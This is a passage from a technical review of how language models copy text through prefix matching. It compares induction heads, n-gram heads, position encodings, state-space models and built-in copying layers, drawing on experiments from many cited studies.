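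The construction has two layers and collects the prefix in an unusual way. Some heads in the first layer can see only the last m tokens and attend to them equally, with a different m for each head. The remaining heads see everything and have no position information. Jelassi and colleagues call this scheme Hard-ALiBi. If $h_m$ is the average of the last m token vectors, then

$$(m+1)\,h_{m+1} - m\,h_m = \text{the vector of the token } m \text{ places back}$$

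For example, subtracting twice the average of the last two tokens from three times the average of the last three leaves the token two places back. An MLP can do this subtraction, so the model gets each preceding token separately without a head that attends only to the token one fixed distance back.

The construction is also more compact than those that use one-hot vectors. It represents each token by a short pattern of plus and minus signs, about 18 of them for a vocabulary of 50,000. But the patterns overlap, so a prefix with one wrong token can score almost as high as a full match, and the attention has to be very sharp to tell them apart.

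According to the theorem, for strings of between 2k and $V^k$ tokens, the probability of any copying error is smaller than the probability that the original contains a repeated sequence of k tokens. For random strings, this probability is below $T^2/V^k$, twice the count in the table. With 1,000 random letters, the bound is 0.084 at k = 5, but at k = 4 it exceeds 1 and so gives no information. Since k only needs to grow with the logarithm of T, a small increase in the model's size allows it to copy a much longer string. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for text full of repeated phrases, because a repeat is almost certain.

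Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to copy random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Accuracy generally fell as the strings got longer, fastest with RoPE, the rotary position encoding in most current language models, but the model with Hard-ALiBi stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

To find out how many tokens the model matched, the researchers overwrote one run of n letters in each test string with a copy of another. Accuracy hardly changed for n up to 4, but began to fall at n = 5. A head that matches k = 5 tokens would behave this way, because it can still distinguish two copies of a four-letter run by the letter before each copy. On ordinary random strings, the model's accuracy was also close to that of perfect look-up with k = 5.

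The best version had six heads with restricted views, covering windows of one to six tokens. The largest window is just long enough to hold a position's own token and the five before it. This match with k = 5 may be a coincidence, since a 12-layer model could extend the window in later layers. The planted repeats are good behavioural evidence for k = 5, but Jelassi and colleagues did not trace or remove the heads responsible.

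### Models with a fixed memory

*Repeat After Me* mainly compares transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which are recurrent and so have a fixed-size memory. These models cannot look back at the string they are copying to find a match, so they have to store all of it. A memory of M bits can distinguish at most $2^M$ strings, so if M is smaller than $T\log_2 V - 1$, the model must fail on more than half of all strings of length T.

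This limit is fairly generous, since 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice, the state-space models struggled with much shorter strings. They needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When they were trained on 50-letter strings, their accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately on longer ones.

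In another task, the models received a short key and had to output what followed it in a string. State-space models did poorly when the key came after the string, but generalised perfectly to longer strings when it came first. In that case they only had to store the key and what followed it, so their difficulty seems to be storage rather than matching.

Pretrained models differed in the same way. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia transformers trained on the same data. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied web text far better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words made both kinds of model worse, and Mamba more so. Shuffling breaks up repeated phrases, which should make prefix matching easier, so the decline suggests that Pythia also relied on its general ability to predict English.

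Later work has narrowed the gap in learning speed. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) starts training from weights that make a state-space layer behave more like attention. With these weights, a four-layer Mamba learned in a few hundred steps to copy strings twice the training length with reasonable accuracy, whereas earlier work had reported tens of thousands of steps. But better initial weights do not remove the limit on memory.

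Adding some attention layers to a recurrent model overcomes the limit. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) tracked three models with a billion parameters each through training: a transformer, a purely recurrent model, and a hybrid with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence (a matching prefix of four tokens, or k = 4), the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than the other two models', which means it gave the correct token about 10 to 18 per cent less probability.

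In a separate comparison of models with 7 billion parameters, a hybrid predicted most kinds of tokens better than a matched transformer. Its advantage shrank as the repeated sequence grew longer, and almost vanished for long sequences. Both comparisons include only cases in which the earlier continuation recurred, so they measure how well a model uses a correct match and leave out cases in which a long match would have misled it.

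### Copying by content and copying by position

A model can also copy without comparing tokens, by counting how many it has written and copying the token at the next position in the original. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) compared this method with token matching in transformers trained to imitate ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that builds its replies by rearranging pieces of the user's input.

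In one example, the model has to copy the segment "c d e c d f". Suppose it uses a head that matches the last two letters (k = 2) and picks the earliest match. After writing "c d e c d", it looks for "c d", finds the first occurrence and writes "e" instead of "f". With k = 3, it would look for "e c d", which occurs only once, and correctly write "f". A model that copies by position would also write "f", because after writing five letters it fetches the sixth.

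The head with k = 2 would not recover from this mistake. The last two letters are now "d e", which leads to "c", then "d", then "e" again. Unless something else stops it, the output will repeat "c d e" indefinitely.

Copying by position works on any text, but it requires calculating the exact distance from each copied token to its original. That distance depends on the length of the string, so a rule learned on short strings may not work on longer ones. Position-based copying should therefore fail on long text, while content-based copying should fail on repetitive text.

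Friedman and colleagues tested this with eight-layer transformers that had no position encodings. They varied how repetitive the copied segments were, and the results largely matched the prediction. Models trained on segments with little repetition did much worse on repetitive ones, but handled an increase in maximum segment length from 20 to 50 letters better. Models trained on the most repetitive segments did badly on less repetitive ones. Training on moderately repetitive segments gave the best results across the different levels of repetition.

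They also compared attention scores for the right position preceded by the wrong letters with scores for a wrong position preceded by the right letters. In models trained on less repetitive data, the wrong position scored higher once three or more letters matched. Only in the model trained on moderately repetitive data did the right position still score higher at the longest prefix tested. All the models were somewhat sensitive to content, and no head in the final layer used only one method. Friedman and colleagues did not intervene on these heads, so the scores are only correlational evidence of how the models copied.

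Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, report a similar mixture in a two-layer transformer with RoPE, trained to copy binary strings of up to 100 digits. Some attention in the first layer went to the markers around the original string, which could provide information about a token's position. Some went a fixed number of places back, as in a head that collects a prefix. In a failed copy, the final head attended to the right place and also to wrong places nearby, spaced at regular intervals. These observations come from a few attention maps, so they show that both patterns exist but not how much each contributes.

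### After one wrong token

A longer prefix is less ambiguous, but a single error disrupts matching for longer. If a model writes one wrong token, the next k prefixes all contain it, so a head that must match all k tokens of the prefix cannot find the right place again until another mechanism has supplied k correct tokens.

The same problem arises when a passage recurs with small changes, as in a revised contract or a misquoted poem. If each token in the second version independently differs from the first with probability $q$, a $k$-token prefix is unchanged with probability $(1-q)^k$. With one token in twenty changed, about 95 per cent of prefixes are unchanged at $k = 1$, 77 per cent at $k = 5$ and 60 per cent at $k = 10$.

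A head that also responds to partial matches, like those of D'Angelo and colleagues, is much less fragile. Suppose k = 5, all five letters have equal weight, and one of the last five letters is wrong. The correct position still matches four of the five. In 1,000 random letters, the expected number of other positions that match four or more is only about 0.01, so the correct position nearly always has the best match.

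At k = 2, one wrong letter leaves the correct position with only one matching letter, and about 75 other positions match at least as well. So in random text, a head that matches a long prefix and tolerates some errors recovers from a mistake better than one that matches a short prefix. The advantage is smaller in natural text, where near-copies of phrases are common. It is also smaller just after the mistake if the head gives most weight to the newest token.

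A model with both long-prefix and short-prefix heads can also limit the damage, because the short-prefix head can still find the continuation when an older token has changed, as Kissane and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Nobody seems to have measured how the prefix length of a model's heads affects the time it takes to recover from a copying error.

### Repetition and copying errors in pretrained models

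Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to copy paragraphs of scrambled Lorem ipsum filler text, each about 500 tokens long. They compared each copy with its original and found that nearly all errors began at an ambiguous token, one that had more than one successor in the paragraph. Some errors were long insertions from which the model never recovered, much like the loop in the ELIZA example.

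This fits content-based copying, but it is weak evidence about prefix length. Ambiguity is defined by only one token (k = 1), and in 500 tokens made from a small set of Latin words, a large share must be ambiguous. The models got most of the ambiguous tokens right, so they must have used more than the last token. Sorting the errors by the length of the repeated prefix before them would be more informative.

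In one of two 2026 studies that varied repetition directly, Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 binary symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping some at random. Frontier models copied the string correctly less often when the flips affected fewer blocks. Without flips, every prefix recurs once per block, so a model can't use the prefix to tell which block it has reached. A head that matches the previous k symbols would need a k large enough to include a flipped symbol.

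*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on strings made of long runs of the same letter, they sometimes stopped too early or went on too long. In the middle of such a run, a model can't use any prefix that fits inside the run to work out how many letters remain.

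Both studies compare strings of equal length, which matters because errors accumulate. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that perfect copies of long data are rare even when each token is very likely to be right. If a model gets 99.9 per cent of tokens right, it will copy only about 37 per cent of 1,000-token strings without an error. Distance can also reduce accuracy where ambiguity is rare, as *Copy-Paste Language Models* found when ordinary models copied random sequences.

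Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer in 112 of its 500 trials on repetitive strings and in none of its trials on random ones. These failures did not come from choosing the wrong match. Chat models may have learned in training to avoid long, monotonous output, and these tests cannot distinguish that tendency from a failure of attention.

There is little causal evidence on how prefix length affects copying accuracy. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled induction heads, models could no longer copy strings in which every token was different. This result and the ablations by Feucht and colleagues show that such heads cause copying, but neither study varied how many preceding tokens the heads could use. Saanum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by removing a previous-token head, but they measured where an induction head attended, not how accurately the model copied a long string.

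### Making position easier to use

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy binary strings by position rather than by content, up to a length that depends on the size of its weights. One layer is not enough with RoPE or similar encodings, even for strings of at most five digits. They conclude that the lack of position-based copying in models is partly a result of training, not just of limited capacity.

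Wen and colleagues' remedy is to give every token a row and a column, with a new row after each line break. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, matching tokens are in the same column however long the string is. With this change, one-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 tokens copied strings up to 1,000 times as long without error. The basic version loses most of this advantage if something other than a line break separates the two strings, so they also developed a version that learns where rows begin.

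Guo and colleagues keep a single line of text but record each token's distance from a starting marker. They store the distance as remainders after division by several prime numbers. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, the hundredth token has the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9, and no other position up to 5,005 has the same four. A head in the second layer looks for the remainders of the next position and copies whatever is there. At the end of the string it finds the end marker, so the model also knows when to stop. (The theorem in *Repeat After Me* doesn't cover stopping.)

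They trained this two-layer model and several six-layer transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of which contained runs of repeated letters. The table gives the share of perfect copies near that length, averaged over three training runs:

| Position information | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| RoPE | 97% | 81% | 26% |
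| ALiBi (attention falls with distance) | nearly 100% | 93% | 12% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Remainders | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hard-ALiBi, the best scheme in the experiments of Jelassi and colleagues, still copied random letters perfectly but failed on most strings with long runs of the same letter. Its earlier success therefore depended on the strings having few repeats. RoPE did worst in those earlier length tests but much better than Hard-ALiBi on strings with long runs, although its result for a single repeated letter varied widely between training runs.

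The model with remainders fails at a different point. It copied random strings almost perfectly up to 5,000 letters, but at 5,008 letters it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The remainders repeat after position 5,005, so the last few positions have the same remainders as the first few. The model could have told them apart by matching a few preceding letters, but it evidently did not.

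## Building n-gram matching into a model

A designer can also build prefix matching into a model instead of having the model learn it, to test how useful longer prefixes are. If heads that match two or three tokens improve predictions more than heads that match one, the original model was not fully using the longer prefixes. Akyürek and colleagues tried this with the n-gram heads they had found in transformers trained on RegBench, their benchmark of random artificial languages.

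### A head with fixed attention

Their built-in head has no queries or keys. It compares the tokens directly and divides its attention equally among all the positions that follow an exact match. For the current position i and an earlier position j, the attention weight is

$$a_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 1/N_i & \text{if } j < i \text{ and } x_{j-r} = x_{i-r+1} \text{ for } r = 1, \dots, k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

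where $N_i$ is the number of positions that meet the condition. If there are none, all the weights are zero.

This version follows the published code. The paper's printed formula starts one token too far back and so leaves the current token out of the match. For example, in "Orla Venn arrived. Then Orla", a head with k = 1 that followed the printed formula would search for an earlier "Then" and find nothing. With the published code, the head searches for an earlier "Orla" and attends to "Venn".

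The head's output is

$$\text{output}_i = W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j} a_{i,j}\, h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector that position j received from the layer below. Training adjusts only the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, so the head learns how to use the continuations it finds but not where to look for them.

This head ignores partial matches, unlike the trained heads that D'Angelo and colleagues studied. To cover shorter prefixes, Akyürek and colleagues stack three heads, with k = 1, 2 and 3, and leave the rest of the network to combine their outputs. The result can resemble interpolation between prefix lengths.

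The researchers point out that the head can store prefixes in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch, instead of storing the whole text. This lets it be added to recurrent models with little overhead. But the memory still grows with the text, because the head needs a running average for every distinct prefix, and at k = 3 most prefixes in ordinary text are new. Adding such heads therefore gives a recurrent model extra memory as well as a matching rule.

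### What the second and third tokens add

On RegBench, the researchers added the heads to two recurrent architectures, RetNet and GLA (gated linear attention), and trained the resulting models on 2,500 problems. As before, the table reports accuracy and distance from the true probabilities (lower is better).

| Model | Added heads | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | none | 80.0% | 0.392 |
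| RetNet | k = 1 | 81.4% | 0.310 |
| RetNet | k = 1, 2 | 92.5% | 0.229 |
| RetNet | k = 1, 2, 3 | 94.0% | 0.217 |
| GLA | none | 52.6% | 0.624 |
| GLA | k = 1 | 81.9% | 0.302 |
| GLA | k = 1, 2 | 92.9% | 0.211 |
| GLA | k = 1, 2, 3 | 94.6% | 0.207 |
| Transformer | none | 92.6% | 0.203 |

The one-token head raised GLA's accuracy by 29 points but RetNet's by only 1.4, so GLA had probably not learned even ordinary induction from this much data. Adding the head with k = 2 raised both models by 11 points, to about the transformer's level. The head with k = 3 added less than two more points. These results agree with the earlier evidence that transformers solve the task largely by matching two tokens.

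Each added head brings more parameters, and this test had no version with several one-token heads for comparison. But extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain the results, since the heads with k = 2 and k = 3 are the same size and had very different effects.

The researchers did include such a control when they moved to ordinary text. They trained 340-million-parameter language models on 7 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a large text collection. In each model, they replaced both the second and second-to-last layers, each with three n-gram layers that together had as many parameters as the original layer. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

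| Model | No n-gram heads | All heads with k = 1 | Heads with k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style transformer | 16.96 | not reported | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 16.55 | not reported | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 |

The two GLA models with n-gram heads differ only in prefix length. One-token heads lowered perplexity by 0.11, while the mixture lowered it by 0.41, so nearly three quarters of the improvement depended on the longer prefixes. This is good evidence that matching more than one token helps to predict ordinary text, but it doesn't separate the contribution of k = 2 from that of k = 3. The paper also doesn't report how much perplexity varies between training runs, and a difference as small as 0.11 is hard to interpret without that.

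The transformer improved most, by 6.7 per cent, although transformers can learn such heads themselves. One possible reason is that transformers learn these heads slowly, after long plateaus at shorter prefixes, whereas a built-in head works from the first training step. The training run was also fairly short, at about 20 tokens per parameter. If the built-in heads help mainly because they work sooner, their advantage should shrink with longer training.

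The experiment therefore cannot show that larger models would benefit. GPT-2 Small, which has fewer parameters than these models, learned a head that needs two matching tokens without having n-gram matching built in. In the January 2024 version of the paper, Akyürek and colleagues say that current models are bad at learning n-gram heads from text "particularly at 340M parameter scale", which leaves open whether larger models have the same difficulty.

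### Matching past experience in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A transformer can do something similar without changing its weights, by reading a record of its own earlier attempts. It can be taught this by Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on the complete learning histories of other algorithms. Collecting these histories takes a lot of resources, and training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

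Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, added the fixed n-gram layer to a transformer with 20 million parameters, hoping to avoid the slow emergence of induction heads. Each token combines the agent's last action, the resulting reward and the agent's current observation. The researchers tried matching whole tokens and matching only the observations.

Camera images made matching harder because even a slight turn of the camera changes the image. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reduce each image to a 4 × 4 grid of codes. Two images match only if all 16 codes agree.

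In one task, Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key on a grid and then an invisible door. With 100 training tasks and 7.5 million recorded steps, the model with n-gram layers came close to the best possible performance on new tasks. Without those layers, Algorithm Distillation stalled on the same data. The original work on Algorithm Distillation used 204.8 million steps, about 27 times as many, to reach similar performance. That ratio may overstate the reduction in data, because the original work may not have needed all of its steps.

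In Dark Room, a simpler task with a single hidden goal, the researchers had to try just over 20 combinations of training settings to find the best model with n-gram layers, and more than 400 to find the best one without. Neither kind of model generalised when trained on only 10 goals.

These improvements don't seem to depend on longer prefixes. In a 3D version of Dark Room, the score was 0.74 with k = 1, 0.71 with k up to 2 and 0.76 with k up to 3, differences that are within noise. One matching token is probably more specific here than in text, since it can contain an action and a reward as well as a view of the room. Longer prefixes might help more in Key-to-Door, where the agent must remember whether it already has the key, but the comparison did not include that task.

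A control experiment suggests that the matches themselves are useful. When Zisman and colleagues shuffled the attention pattern so that the layer read from the wrong positions, the score was 0.51, close to the 0.52 of a model without the layer. The extra parameters alone therefore did not help, and bad matches did little harm.

### Exact and fuzzy look-up in interpretable models

N-gram matching can also replace most of the language model. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* so that a person could trace predictions back to particular passages. They started from Infini-gram, which finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in a large reference corpus, then counts which tokens followed it there. They added a hand-built induction head that searches the prompt itself.

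The head can search for exact or fuzzy matches. For fuzzy matching, a small transformer with three or four layers turns each passage into a vector, and the similarity of two passages with vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{0.1}\right)$$

An exact match counts as 1, and a passage with a cosine of 0.9 counts as 0.37 of a match. The head adds up these fractional counts for each possible next token and divides each sum by the total for all tokens. This is the same as applying a softmax to the cosines multiplied by 10, so the fuzzy search is a kind of attention head. The researchers trained the small transformer to give passages similar vectors when a large language model would predict similar next tokens after them.

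The combined model uses an exact match only if it is longer than 8 tokens, or 9 with the Llama 2 tokenizer. Otherwise it uses the fuzzy search. It looks for exact matches in both the reference corpus and the prompt and takes the longer one, or the one from the prompt if they are equal in length. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct, with prompts of up to 1,024 tokens and a reference corpus of 9 billion tokens of web text.

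| Method | BabyLM (simple English) | FineWeb (web text) | Pile (mixed sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search of the prompt | 36.7% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Fuzzy search of the prompt | 41.1% | 25.2% | 38.7% |
| Infini-gram | 16.7% | 25.5% | 22.7% |
| Combined model | 41.8% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | 46.9% | 39.0% | 52.3% |

Fuzzy search had its advantage when the longest exact match in the prompt was shorter than three tokens, as it was in most cases. Long exact matches are reliable but too rare in a short text to be enough on their own. Partial matches ease the same problem in the heads D'Angelo and colleagues trained.

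A much larger corpus makes exact matches more useful. With 383 billion reference tokens, Infini-gram alone reached 39.3 per cent accuracy on FineWeb, and adding the induction head lowered this to 38.0 per cent. This is probably because the combined model ignores corpus matches of 9 tokens or fewer, although many of these are good evidence in such a large corpus. On BabyLM, which differs more from the corpus, the induction head still raised accuracy from 33.5 to 49.4 per cent. Llama-2-7b was much more accurate than either method, with 57.1 per cent on FineWeb and 62.2 per cent on BabyLM.

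The model is also only partly interpretable. A user can see which passages led to a prediction and how much each one contributed. But the fuzzy similarities come from a neural network, so it is harder to see why two passages count as similar.

Kim and colleagues also used the fuzzy search to speed up large models through speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. This reduced the time per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 71 to 31 milliseconds on BabyLM. Using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to make the guesses reduced it only to 38 milliseconds.

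The final version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), reports accuracy gains of up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models. The method also improved predictions of the next brain response by 20 per cent in scans of people listening to language.

### Combining neighbouring tokens inside attention

A standard attention layer cannot match several tokens on its own because their information must first be combined. In *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine it with a convolution, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for the last few tokens. The layer applies the convolution just before it compares queries with keys.

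They test the layer on a task they call N-gram associative recall. The last N tokens of a text have occurred exactly once before, and the model must return the token that followed them. They prove that one such layer can solve the task for texts up to any chosen length. The query is a weighted sum of the last k tokens, with k = N for this task, and the keys are the same sums shifted by one place. The layer rescales the query and keys to length 1.

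This is close to the circuit with a recent-tokens head and powers of 3, except that the convolution replaces the earlier head. The proof shows that almost any set of weights works, but equal weights do not. The attention scores need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, but they also contain a constant that depends on the weights. This constant can make the required scores rise as steeply with prefix length as they do with powers of 3.

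Li and colleagues tested several models on N-gram recall, including Mamba and standard attention. Only the convolutional model could solve the task on texts longer than those it was trained on. Convolutions over 21 tokens also lowered the perplexity of Pythia language models, but longer matching is only one of many possible reasons.

Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, apply the convolution to the attention scores instead of the token vectors. The score between positions i and j becomes a weighted sum of the scores between nearby positions:

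$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \sum_{p,\,q} \theta_{p,q}\; \text{query}_{i-p} \cdot \text{key}_{j-q}$$

Such a layer could work as an order-k induction head without relying on earlier layers. If θ is positive only where q = p + 1, the score compares the current token with the one before j, the previous token with the one two before j, and so on. The circuit with separate lag heads uses the same sum over matching places. The convolutions in the paper's language models cover enough positions for k = 5.

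In the paper's synthetic task, however, the order of the letters does not matter. The model reads blocks of five or eight random letters and has to find the one that contains two given letters. When the models had to output a whole five-letter block, standard transformers were wrong 52 per cent of the time on average and the new models 0.1 per cent. The transformers' results varied enormously between the three training runs, so some of them must have learned the task. Standard attention can therefore combine two tokens, but the failures show that this is hard to learn.

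The method lowered average perplexity from 11.25 to 11.09 in language models with 880 million parameters. But it also mixes attention between heads and changes how the model normalizes their outputs, so longer matching may account for little of that gain.

### A copying head at the output

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) builds in copying at a larger scale but leaves the matching for the model to learn. The added head sits beside the model's normal output layer. It compares the final vector at the current position with the final vectors at all positions so far, which gives attention weights α. It then adds each position's weight directly to the probability of the token there:

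$$p(s) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{normal}}(s) + \lambda \sum_{j\,:\,x_j = s} \alpha_j$$

The model also learns λ, the share of the prediction that comes from copying. This share falls towards zero when there is nothing useful to copy.

The head compares vectors that have passed through the whole network, so they can summarise any number of preceding tokens or encode features such as the topic. The head therefore has no fixed prefix length, and is closer to Kim and colleagues' fuzzy search than to an n-gram head.

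The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the largest size, models with the added head reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 times as fast with full attention, and twice as fast when the other heads could attend only to the last 256 tokens. Built-in copying can therefore still help at scales well beyond the one at which Akyürek and colleagues tested n-gram heads.

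The clearest improvement was in copying. When a sequence of 1,024 random tokens appeared twice, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 of uniform guessing. With the added head, the model predicted the second copy almost perfectly. It also had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. As with the standard induction score, k = 1 is nearly always enough on random text, so the test is weak evidence about longer prefixes.

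The improvement may come mainly from a stronger training signal rather than from better matching. The normal output layer turns a vector with at most a few thousand entries into a score for every token in the vocabulary. During training, the error signal passes back through the same narrow vector, and in the smallest model it lost more than 99 per cent of its magnitude. The copying head scores positions instead of vocabulary items, so more of the signal gets through.

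Two controls support this explanation. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the copying head's error signal from reaching the rest of the network. Models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 symbols is small enough to avoid the bottleneck, did not benefit. Fixed n-gram heads do not bypass the output layer in this way, so we cannot infer from the copying-head results whether n-gram heads would also help at 1.7 billion parameters.
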